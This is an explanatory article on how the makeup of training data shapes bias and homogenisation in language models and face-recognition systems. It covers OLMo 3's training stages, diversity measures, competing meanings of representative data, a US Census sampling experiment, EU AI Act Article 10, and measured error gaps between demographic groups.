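# How the composition of training data affects bias and sameness in AI outputs

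## How training data enter a model, and how bias and sameness are measured

Language models and image generators learn from very large collections of text and pictures, much of which their developers gather from the web. Their output tends to favour some groups or views over others (bias) and to vary less than what people write or draw (homogenisation). Critics often blame both on the training data and propose using data that are more diverse or more representative. How well that works depends on how much of the problem the data cause. Data composition means the sources, groups, languages, views and styles that a dataset contains, and their proportions. It is one of several things that shape an output, and developers train a model on a series of datasets.

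### The stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software then draws one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model's parameters (its millions or billions of internal numbers) are adjusted to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a huge corpus. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a certain phrase in the corpus continues with A in 70% of cases and with B in the other 30%. If the model gives A probability q and B probability 1 − q, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is exactly 0.7. Pretraining therefore pulls a model towards the proportions in its data, including any skews, which is the best reason to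 expect the data's composition to affect its outputs.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, built a family of models. The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from program code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents, removed spam, adult pages, non-English text and duplicates, and kept 9.7 billion. It then trained many small models on different blends of topics and chose the blend with the best predicted test scores, which gave science and software a much larger share than they have online. The choice of tests therefore partly determined the balance of topics in the training data, and may affect which subjects the models handle best.

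Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant, commonly in three steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning (often with direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and reinforcement learning (RL). The table shows what each stage used for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

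| Stage | One item of data | Amount | What training raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A stretch of text | 5.93 trillion tokens | The probability of the next token |
| SFT | A request and an answer to imitate | 2.27 million examples | The probability of that answer |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | A request with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs | The probability of the better answer relative to the worse |
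| RL | A request and a way to score answers | 105,000 requests | The average score |

Other models, chiefly the Chinese models QwQ-32B (Alibaba) and R1 (DeepSeek), wrote most of the answers in the SFT data. In the preference data, one strong Alibaba model wrote every better answer and one weak model wrote every worse answer. Many of the requests came from real users and cover a wide range of subjects, so a dataset can have narrow answers even when its questions are varied.

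The RL data contain no answers to imitate, so the model produces its own and a program scores them. A mathematical answer gets 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, while a second language model grades open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1. This objective treats minority answers quite differently from pretraining. Suppose the grader gives answer A 0.6 and answer B 0.5. A model that answers A with probability q and B otherwise scores 0.5 + 0.1q on average, so it does best by always answering A. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, which slows this shift toward A. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out to allow freer updates.

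*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens for the whole OLMo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining text. The stages overlap in content. Before post-training, OLMo 3 goes through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that includes instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model has learned from some assistant-style text.

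### Why research relies on open models

Researchers need to know what a model was trained on to trace its outputs back to the data, but many developers who let anyone download a finished model don't release its training corpus. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) therefore trained 16 models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a public corpus and a deduplicated copy of it. They fed the text to the models in a fixed order and released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each model. With this setup, they could repeat part of the training with altered text. They repeated the last 7%, and in another run the last 21%, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and gender bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted. Since the rest of the training stayed the same, the change in the text is the natural explanation. Comparing two commercial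 chatbots cannot isolate the effect of data, size or post-training, because the chatbots differ in all three.

Pythia consists only of base models, while OLMo and Apertus, an open family from Switzerland, extend the same openness to post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) chose these families because their training data are known and because the developers of three of the base models had released a checkpoint after each stage. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model has three lines of post-training: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies RL directly, without SFT. Researchers can compare such checkpoints to see at which stage a property appears. However, models of 7 billion parameters are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so results from them may not hold for those systems.

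### Bias, homogenisation and echo chambers

Bias is a systematic skew in outputs, such as unequal error rates between groups, stereotyped associations, or a lean towards some views. Homogenisation is only defined relative to a baseline. It means that outputs are more alike than, for example, the training data, human answers to the same question, or the outputs of an earlier version of the model.

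Bias and sameness can occur separately. A model's love stories about nurses would be varied but biased if it wrote a thousand of them, each with its own plot, and made every nurse a woman. If a model was asked to choose between two equally good job candidates and always replied with the same sentence, advising the employer to toss a coin, its answers would be uniform but favour nobody.

Bias and sameness can also occur together. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) gives the example of a request for a love story about a nurse. By default, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about a woman in a heterosexual relationship. When the opening words made the nurse a man, same-sex couples became more common, and in some samples the model changed the story to make the nurse a woman. Most real nurses are women, so whether the default counts as bias depends partly on whether the data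 and outputs ought to match the workforce. But if nine in ten nurses are women in the data and all of them are women in the stories, the loss of variety has increased the skew.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, distinguish two forms of sameness: repetition within one model, which gives similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and homogeneity between models, where systems from different developers give similar answers. If one model always answers "blue" and another always answers "green", each is completely repetitive, but the two never agree, so a user can get more variety by asking both. If both models instead draw on the same hundred colours in the same proportions, each gives varied answers, but the second adds no colour that the first lacks.

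An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly encounter views they already hold, and those views grow stronger. The term describes a relation between people and what they read, not a property of a set of texts. A chatbot that agreed with each user could therefore put every user in an echo chamber even if its answers varied widely overall. If it gave everyone the same answer instead, it would homogenise without sorting people by opinion.

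### Measures of bias and variety

*StereoSet* (2020), a test for language models, provides a common measure of stereotyping. In a sample item given in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025), the context describes a man as an Arab from the Middle East, and the model is given three continuations: that he is probably a terrorist, that he is a pacifist, and an unrelated remark about a dog that wants a walk. The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model ranks the stereotype above its opposite. A score of 50% means no overall preference, and a higher score means a preference for stereotypes.

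A model can also get a good score of 50% by choosing at random, so the test includes the unrelated option and separately scores how often the model prefers a meaningful continuation. A model could also reach 50% by always endorsing stereotypes about one group and always reversing them for another. The average would hide both biases, so results for each group matter as well.

Variety is harder to measure, because texts can differ in words, grammar or meaning. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, measured all three in the output of six models. Variety of words had almost no relation to variety of meaning, with a correlation of −0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Guo and colleagues also distinguish variety among answers to one request from variety across answers to different requests, which can be high simply because the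 requests differ.

To measure how similar texts are in meaning, researchers mostly use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 requests and averaged the similarity over all 1,225 pairs in each set of 50. The same calculation with answers from two different models gives cross-model similarity.

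The raw similarity score needs careful interpretation, because fifty essays about rain will resemble each other simply by being about rain. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers drawn from the whole pool of requests have similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, which they present only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline. They find that much of the measured sameness comes from answering the same request, though some remains after they allow for this. A similarity of 0.8 between model answers becomes informative when human answers to the same request score, say, 0.6.

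Entropy is easier to interpret when answers fall into clear kinds. If the kinds have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when every answer is of the same kind, and it grows as the answers spread out. The exponential of H, called the effective number, is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same entropy. With four equally common kinds, the effective number is 4. If one kind makes up 97% of the answers and the other three 1% each, it drops to about 1.2, although a plain count of kinds would still be four.

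Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, carried this idea, which they took from ecology, over to items that resemble each other only in part. One writes the similarity of every pair among n items into a table (a matrix K), divides it by n, computes its eigenvalues λᵢ, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and treats them as if they were shares:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when all are completely dissimilar. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated texts (s = 0) score 2, and two texts with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38. Unlike average dissimilarity, the score grows in proportion to the number of equally common, unrelated kinds in a sample. When that number goes from four to eight, the score doubles, but average dissimilarity rises only from 0.75 to 0.875.

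Even so, the result depends on what one compares. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), on "vibe coding" (making software by telling an AI model what one wants), reports that 73 websites were as varied as 12 completely different ones, using a version of the score that gives more weight to common designs. The number rose to 16.3 when the comparison covered only the top of each page.

### One dataset, several outputs

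The same data can produce different degrees of variety, as the 70/30 case shows. Suppose the model has learned its data perfectly and gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, so the effective number is 1.84. Before software draws an answer, it usually applies a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.6, the value that Ettinger and colleagues used to evaluate OLMo 3, 0.7 becomes 0.552 and 0.3 becomes 0.134. After rescaling, A has about 80% and B about 20%, and the effective number falls to 1.64. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the most likely answer, A, so the effective number is 1.

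Rarer answers lose more. An answer with a share of 5% against 95% in the data comes up less than 1% of the time at T = 0.6. OLMo 3's evaluations also used a cut-off, top-p, of 0.95, which keeps only the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%. Applied after the temperature, it removes the rare answer altogether. (The example treats each answer as a single token; in a long text the same sharpening happens at every token.)

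In all these cases the data stayed the same. Someone who saw only the 80/20 output might conclude that the corpus was more lopsided than it is. The training objective and post-training can also shift the proportions, as the RL example showed. Rios-Sialer likewise distinguishes among gaps in the data, a model's failure to reproduce the data's full spread, and the effects of post-training. The composition of the data still affects the output, since a 62/38 split would give 70/30 at T = 0.6, and an even split stays even at any temperature above zero. Changing the data can offset a later distortion if the size of that distortion is known.

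### When sameness is a fault

Whether sameness is a problem depends on the request. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort requests into eight types according to which differences between answers a user would find meaningful. If a question has one correct answer, such as the sum of 17 and 25, no differences are meaningful. Answers to a mathematical problem should keep the same solution but may vary the method. Stories may vary in plot, setting or tone, and a request for advice may call for different points of view.

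To check the scheme, 22 annotators judged whether 105 pairs of answers differed in a meaningful way. Judgements by language models given the type of task had correlations of 0.9 or more with the annotators' judgements. Embedding measures reached about 0.8 overall but only 0.43 on questions with one correct answer, where two texts may be worded quite differently and still mean the same thing to the user. The study was small, and all the answers came from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

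Jain and colleagues also tested ways to make models' answers more varied. General instructions to give different answers, and higher temperatures, led models to give on average two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. At least one of the two had to be wrong, but a measure that only counts distinct answers would record an improvement. When the instructions named the kind of variety that suited the task, GPT-4o and two other commercial models gave a single answer to those questions and more varied responses to open-ended ones.

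## What it means for a dataset to be representative

Critics of biased AI systems often ask for more representative training data, but "representative" has several meanings. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the term's history and found that people use it to describe a typical example, a sample with the same proportions as the population, or a sample that includes every group. A dataset can be representative in one sense but far from representative in another.

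### From a miniature to a method

Statisticians have argued about representativeness since 1895, when Anders Nicolai Kiaer, the head of Norway's statistical office, proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute. Some members thought it dangerous to let a part stand for the whole, and one objected that calculation could not replace the observation of facts. Kiaer promised an "approximate miniature" of the population, including its extremes, and described two ways to get one. One was to select people by arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody could favour a class or an occupation. The other was to use census figures to decide how many people to survey in each county, and to have interviewers visit rich and poor homes as well as middle-class ones.

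Arbitrary or random selection is unbiased on average, but a single sample can still be unbalanced. Deliberate selection can make a sample match the population on variables the statistician already knows. For other variables, it relies on their correlation with the known ones. Chasalow and Levy repeat a classroom example in which the average length of people's right arms is estimated by picking people whose left arms are of average length. This works because a person's two arms are nearly the same length, but few survey variables are so closely related.

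The Institute endorsed both approaches in 1926. A 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman helped establish stratified random sampling, which divides the population into groups (strata) and draws at random within each. In the theory that grew from this work, people can have different chances of selection as long as those chances are known, because analysts can then weight the answers to correct for them. Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method, not the sample, and a representative method can produce a quite disproportionate sample.

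People post text on the web for their own reasons, and someone who posts a thousand times may be in the corpus a thousand times. Nobody knows the chance that a given person's views end up in the corpus, so a developer cannot compute weights as a survey statistician would.

Kiaer wanted a sample to match the population on more than a few chosen variables. He compared the population and the sample to a large and a small barrel. If repeated checks find the same mixture in both, one can study the small barrel closely and draw conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and Levy call this ideal universal representativeness, a proportional match on every variable at once, and argue that it is impossible. Nobody can check every variable, and the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables. A sample of 50 women under 40 and 50 men over 40 might have the same balance of sexes and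 the same balance of ages as a town, yet it contains no women over 40. The ideal also leads to a regress. If a country contains a miniature of itself, a perfect miniature should contain a smaller one, and so on down to samples too small to represent anything.

In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", which Chasalow and Levy retell, a group tries to assemble delegates for all of humanity but cannot decide what each one represents. One member might represent cattlemen, Uruguayans, men with red beards or people sitting in armchairs. In the end, the only adequate congress is the world itself. Anyone who builds a real sample has to choose a few variables and ignore the others.

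### Reflection, coverage and typical examples

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted the uses of "representative sample" into six senses. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022), Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard checked which of these senses machine-learning researchers use. They read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, and 32 from ICCV 2021, a computer vision conference. A single paper could use several senses.

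| Sense | What it refers to | NeurIPS papers | ICCV papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | A claim to be representative, with no reason given | 10 (9%) | 2 (6%) |
| Miniature | Groups with the same shares as in the population | 15 (14%) | 10 (31%) |
| Selective forces | Whether anything favoured some items over others | 41 (38%) | 7 (22%) |
| Typical or ideal case | Single items that stand for a group | 14 (13%) | 4 (13%) |
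| Coverage | Inclusion of the population's variety | 66 (61%) | 27 (84%) |
| Sampling method | A description of how the data were collected | 108 (100%) | 30 (94%) |

"Representative" meant coverage far more often than it meant a miniature of the population, although the miniature is closer to the dictionary definition. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suspect that this is partly because NeurIPS recommended "datasheets for datasets", a documentation template that asks whether a sample is representative and gives geographic coverage as its example.

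Some claims of representativeness were very broad. One paper called its dataset of questions about time, sampled from Wikipedia, representative of all possible time-sensitive information. Other papers were more careful. One noted that two-thirds of its collection of church buildings came from Germany, France, the UK and Spain, and attributed this to how active the local Wikipedia volunteers were.

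Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend replacing the six senses with three measurable concepts. The first is **reflection**, which means that the sample has the same distribution as the population. Researchers can check this by comparing averages or by measuring the distance between the whole distributions. If the two distributions are pictured as piles of earth, the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance is the least work, calculated as amount times distance, needed to turn one pile into the other. A distance of zero means perfect reflection.

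**Coverage** means that the sample contains the population's variety, whatever the proportions. For items that fall into categories, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measure it with entropy. For items described by vectors they use geometric diversity, the volume of the shape that the vectors span:

G = √det(DᵀD)

where the columns of D are the vectors. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of s span an area of √(1 − s²). That is 1 if they are unrelated, 0.6 if s is 0.8, and 0 if they are identical. The measure can compare only samples of equal size. Entropy has a different weakness, since it takes the list of categories as given, and a group missing from the list cannot lower the score.

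The third concept is **representatives**, typical examples that each stand for a group, such as its average or most common member. The measure is how far the group's members lie from their representative. Typical examples suit a summary or a textbook, but as training data they would leave out the variety within each group. A model that learned about nurses only from the most typical nurse would probably describe the same one every time.

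### One sample cannot serve both aims

Suppose that 90% of a population belongs to group A and 10% to group B, and that a developer can sample only 1,000 people. Reflection requires 900 people from A and 100 from B, which gives an entropy of 0.33, or an effective number of 1.4 groups. Coverage in its strongest form requires 500 from each, which gives an entropy of 0.69, or an effective number of 2 groups, the highest possible for two groups. No sample of 1,000 can meet both requirements.

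Weighting reduces this conflict for surveys. If each answer from A counts 1.8 times and each answer from B 0.2 times, the even sample reproduces the population's average, but with different precision. On a yes-or-no question that splits both groups evenly, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) for group B falls from 5 percentage points with 100 people to 2.2 with 500, while for the whole population it rises from 1.6 to 2.0. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study of suicide attempts that used this method. Its US survey data deliberately included extra Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, and weights then restored the national proportions. The method requires knowing which group each item belongs to and how large the groups really are, and developers seldom know either for web text.

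A weaker form of coverage requires only enough members of every group, which is easier to achieve with a larger dataset. If 1,000 members of a group are enough and the group makes up 0.9% of the population, a proportional sample of about 111,000 people will contain them. Pretraining corpora are so large that even a small share can be a lot of text. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up a tiny share of OLMo 3's pretraining mix, but that share is still more than two billion tokens.

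Making a corpus larger does not change the proportions of the groups in it, and a model learns those proportions too. A model trained on a huge proportional corpus would therefore probably write competently about a small group when asked about it, but leave the group out of most answers to requests that do not mention it.

The number of groups also grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 people cannot include one person from each. Including a hundred people from each would require a sample of 102,400. Twenty such attributes make over a million combinations. Developers who balanced the photographs of people in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, ran into this limit and could balance only one attribute at a time.

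### A test on US Census data

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the two aims using the records of 195,665 people with jobs in California from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. They predicted the logarithm of each person's income from nine facts, including age, sex, race, education and weekly working hours. In each of five rounds, they set aside a different fifth of the people for testing. They trained one linear regression on the remaining 156,532 people and three others, each on a sample of 31,306 of them.

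For the miniature, they divided people into 54 groups by sex, race and age band, and drew at random from each group in proportion to its size. They designed the other two samples for coverage. The second, the density sample, gave a higher chance of selection to people who were less like their nearest neighbours in the data. The third used a determinantal point process (DPP), a random procedure that favours sets with high geometric diversity.

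To measure fairness, they compared White people, who made up 62.2% of the California data, with Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. They also ran a yes-or-no version of the task that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the table, the prediction gap is the largest difference between cumulative distributions of predicted income, where 0 means group membership makes no difference. The recognition gap is the difference in how often the model correctly identified White and Native American high earners.

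| Training data | Mean squared error | Prediction gap | Accuracy (yes/no task) | Recognition gap (yes/no task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 156,532 people | 0.7912 | 0.229 | 76.7% | 29.7 points |
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.240 | 76.7% | 31.6 points |
| Density sample | 0.8321 | 0.164 | 75.6% | 25.0 points |
| DPP sample | 0.7989 | 0.214 | 76.3% | 29.4 points |

Compared with the miniature, the density sample raised the average error by 5% and cut the prediction gap by about a third. A smaller prediction gap is not necessarily an improvement, because real incomes differ between the groups and a model could close the gap by predicting less accurately. The recognition gap is more informative because it covers people who actually have high incomes. It fell by more than six points but remained large.

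The full dataset had the same composition as the miniature but five times as many people, including about 1,400 Native Americans compared with about 280. Its errors and gaps did not differ reliably from the miniature's. In this experiment, each group's share of the data mattered more than its absolute number of people, which is evidence against the idea that a model will work well for a group once the dataset contains enough of its members.

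A higher coverage score did not guarantee a fairer model either. The DPP sample was the most racially varied by entropy, with an effective number of 7.0 out of nine categories, against 6.2 for the density sample and 3.3 for the miniature. But on three of the four fairness measures, its improvement over the miniature was too small to distinguish from chance. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that such methods help a minority only if its members are distinct from the rest of the data. They cite work in which searching for geometrically diverse images did not reliably improve the balance of men and women, because the vectors for images of men and women were not distinct enough.

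The ranking changed when the California models were applied to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. The density sample gave lower errors than the miniature in 41 of these 50 places, and its error was about 4% lower on average. When the models were trained on Massachusetts data, the miniature again did better in Massachusetts and in similar states such as Connecticut and New Jersey, but the density sample did better on average across the country. A miniature of one place is the best choice for a system that will be used only there, but a sample with wide coverage gives some protection if the system is used elsewhere or the population changes.

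These were small models with one task. A linear regression uses the same coefficients for everybody, so a better fit for one group tends to mean a worse fit for another. A more flexible model could treat the groups differently and might lose less accuracy, so these results don't show how large the trade-off would be in language models.

### Which population, and whose categories

The models in the Census experiment had a definite target population, people with jobs in California, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no such clear target. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault and other makers of safety-critical systems, points out that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. It recommends defining the conditions in which a system will operate,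 treating those as the population, and restricting the system's use if the conditions are not fully known.

Showing that a dataset is representative is feasible for breast X-rays, which all show the same part of the body and vary mainly with factors such as age and genetics. Delseny and colleagues think it is much harder for text and for pictures of open environments, because there is no obvious way to measure differences in meaning between two distributions. It is easier to find evidence that a dataset is unrepresentative, for instance by flagging new inputs that look unlike anything in it.

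The web is one population that a general-purpose language model's training data could represent. Web text is the easiest to collect, but sampling it means sampling texts rather than people, so prolific writers and automated sites have the most weight. Developers who filter and rebalance web text, as the OLMo 3 team did, also change its proportions.

A dataset could also represent the speakers of a language. This would give weight to people who rarely write online, such as the very old, but only if somebody recorded what they have to say. Or a developer could aim to represent the model's users, since they are affected by its answers. But who uses a model depends partly on its earlier training data. If a model works badly in Swahili, few Swahili speakers will use it, so a dataset matched to its users would contain little Swahili and the model would continue to work badly in it. Representing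 humanity as a whole would make English a minority language in the corpus, and the developer would still have to decide whether to count each person, each country or each culture equally.

None of these populations suits every request. Somebody who asks how to fill in a tax form wants the actual rule, no matter how many people misunderstand it. A novelist who needs names for traders in a Lagos market wants names used in Lagos, no matter how common those names are among users or on the web.

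Even people who agree on which population a dataset should represent may disagree about whether the data should match the world as it is. Chasalow and Levy take an example from the historian Dan Bouk. In the 1880s, US life insurers charged Black customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and defended this with figures from the 1870 census and other sources that showed higher death rates among Black people. Campaigners against the practice made two arguments. One was that death rates recorded so soon after slavery need not hold in a free future, which newer and better data could have tested. The other was that Black customers had a right to equal treatment whatever the figures showed, so better data had no bearing on it.

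The same disagreement applies to stories about nurses, where an even split of men and women reflects either a view about what the workforce should be or a refusal to guess. The dataset's purpose can sometimes settle the disagreement. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote the creators of SynthBio, a set of artificial biographies, who balanced it by gender and nationality so that researchers could test models on a more uniform population than the real one. An even split suits a test of whether a model handles men and women equally well, but it would skew a model's estimate of how many nurses are men.

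Someone must also decide which groups a representative dataset should include. For *Middletown*, their 1929 study of an American town, Robert and Helen Lynd looked for a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They chose Muncie, Indiana, partly because it had few Black and foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and they excluded Black residents from their results. Newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of the nation. George Gallup's early opinion polls also seem to have included too few women, immigrants, Black Americans and poor people. Chasalow and Levy report that this was partly because these groups did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter.

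The choice of categories also affects the measures. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used the survey's nine race categories and two sexes. Merging the smaller race categories would have lowered the entropy of every sample containing them, even though the people in each sample would be the same.

One response is to let the people whom a system affects help choose the categories. Chasalow and Levy are sympathetic to this idea but note that people don't gain control over how a dataset is used by appearing in it or advising on it. Some researchers and activists ask companies to leave certain groups out, because accurate data about a vulnerable group can also be used to surveil it. Choosing typical people can also conflict with choosing knowledgeable ones. From the 1860s, the US Department of Agriculture estimated harvests with help from volunteers chosen for their good judgement, who were deliberately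 not typical farmers. Random sampling eventually replaced them and solved accuracy problems, but it also ended their long relationship with the department.

### What the law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires representative data for high-risk AI systems, a class that includes some systems used in employment, education and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The data must also be as complete as possible for the intended purpose and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must take account of the system's particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Several datasets can meet these requirements together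 even if none of them does so alone.

The references to purpose and setting largely determine which population the data should represent. A tool for sorting job applications in Portugal needs data suited to applicants in Portugal, and the results from California show why data from elsewhere may be unsuitable. The Article does not specify whether "sufficiently representative" means the right proportions (reflection) or enough of each group (coverage). Its mention of statistical properties suggests reflection, but the word "sufficiently" fits coverage better, as does the duty in the same Article to look for and reduce biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

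Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, the law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text on data quality, states both aims, that the system should perform as intended and that it should not become a source of discrimination. In the Census experiment, the miniature served the first aim better and the density sample served the second better. A provider could probably defend either choice under the present wording. The Commission's non-binding summary of the Article leaves out the qualifications and calls for data that are representative and free of errors.

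These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

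The amendment also replaced paragraph 5 of Article 10 with a new Article 4a. The old paragraph had allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as extending the legal basis for such processing. Providers need some such permission because they cannot check a group's share of a dataset without knowing who belongs to the group.

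Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity under the Act once the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it. The two most relevant drafts are prEN 18284, which covers dataset quality and is to define metrics for representativeness, and prEN 18283, which covers bias. Davenport (2025), head of the group drafting both, wrote in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* that help was welcome with the section on measures of bias. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed both standards as under development.

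The committee responsible ran into this problem when it surveyed its own members and observers about diversity. Of 195 eligible people, 146 replied. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) cautions that even with this response rate, "the dataset's representativeness cannot be fully guaranteed". The population was small and fully known, but the quarter who did not reply may differ from those who did.

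Widespread use alone does not bring a chatbot's training corpus under Article 10, because the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to such services more directly. They require providers to take effective steps to improve the quality of training data and to increase its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, but they do not define diversity. A dataset can be diverse without reflecting any particular population, so a provider could add sources, languages, regions or opinions, with quite different effects on what the model learns.

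## Balancing images of people: face analysis and CLIP

Photographs of faces are good for testing whether more diverse data reduce bias, because a program's mistakes are easy to count for each group. The best-known count dates from 2017, when *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, classified faces as male or female.

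### Gender Shades and the second test

Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. People in the darker half of the scale made up 46.4% of the collection, compared with 20.4% and 13.8% of two public face collections that researchers then used for tests. The table shows the percentage of each group that the programs misclassified.

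| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, would not have known about these differences. The photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on only the South African members, whose photographs were of consistent quality. Among them, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the others.

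None of the companies disclosed its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the errors but not trace their cause. They thought that skin colour might not fully explain the errors, and that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. In a second test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, about 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM, and overall accuracy had risen. Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which were not in the first test, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. Microsoft and IBM stressed the importance of training data in their announcements, but they may also have changed their algorithms, and outsiders could not separate the two effects.

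### Error gaps in 2025 and 2026

Some police forces still use face recognition software whose error rates differ widely by race and sex. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the program that British police use to search custody photographs for an unknown person's face. The laboratory built a database of about 180,000 photographs, divided evenly by sex and among Asian, Black and White people, and searched it for volunteers who were not in it. At a match threshold of 0.8, the program returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

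At a threshold of 0.9, which requires a closer resemblance, the false matches disappeared. But the program then found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, with rates of 98% for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. Changing the threshold therefore changed which errors affected which groups, even though the training data stayed the same.

This version of the software came out in 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the replacement can combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups at some settings. Disputes continue over live cameras, as Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial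 recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes. A separate test of the same technology found a difference between Black and white men that was not statistically significant.

More diverse training data would help with only some of these errors. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page collecting the US standards agency's face recognition tests, separates false matches from missed matches. False matches can be more common in a group that was under-represented in training. Missed matches often come from poor photographs, such as an underexposed picture of a dark-skinned person or one taken by a camera set too low for a tall person. Better lighting or an adjustable camera would do more to prevent those than more diverse training data.

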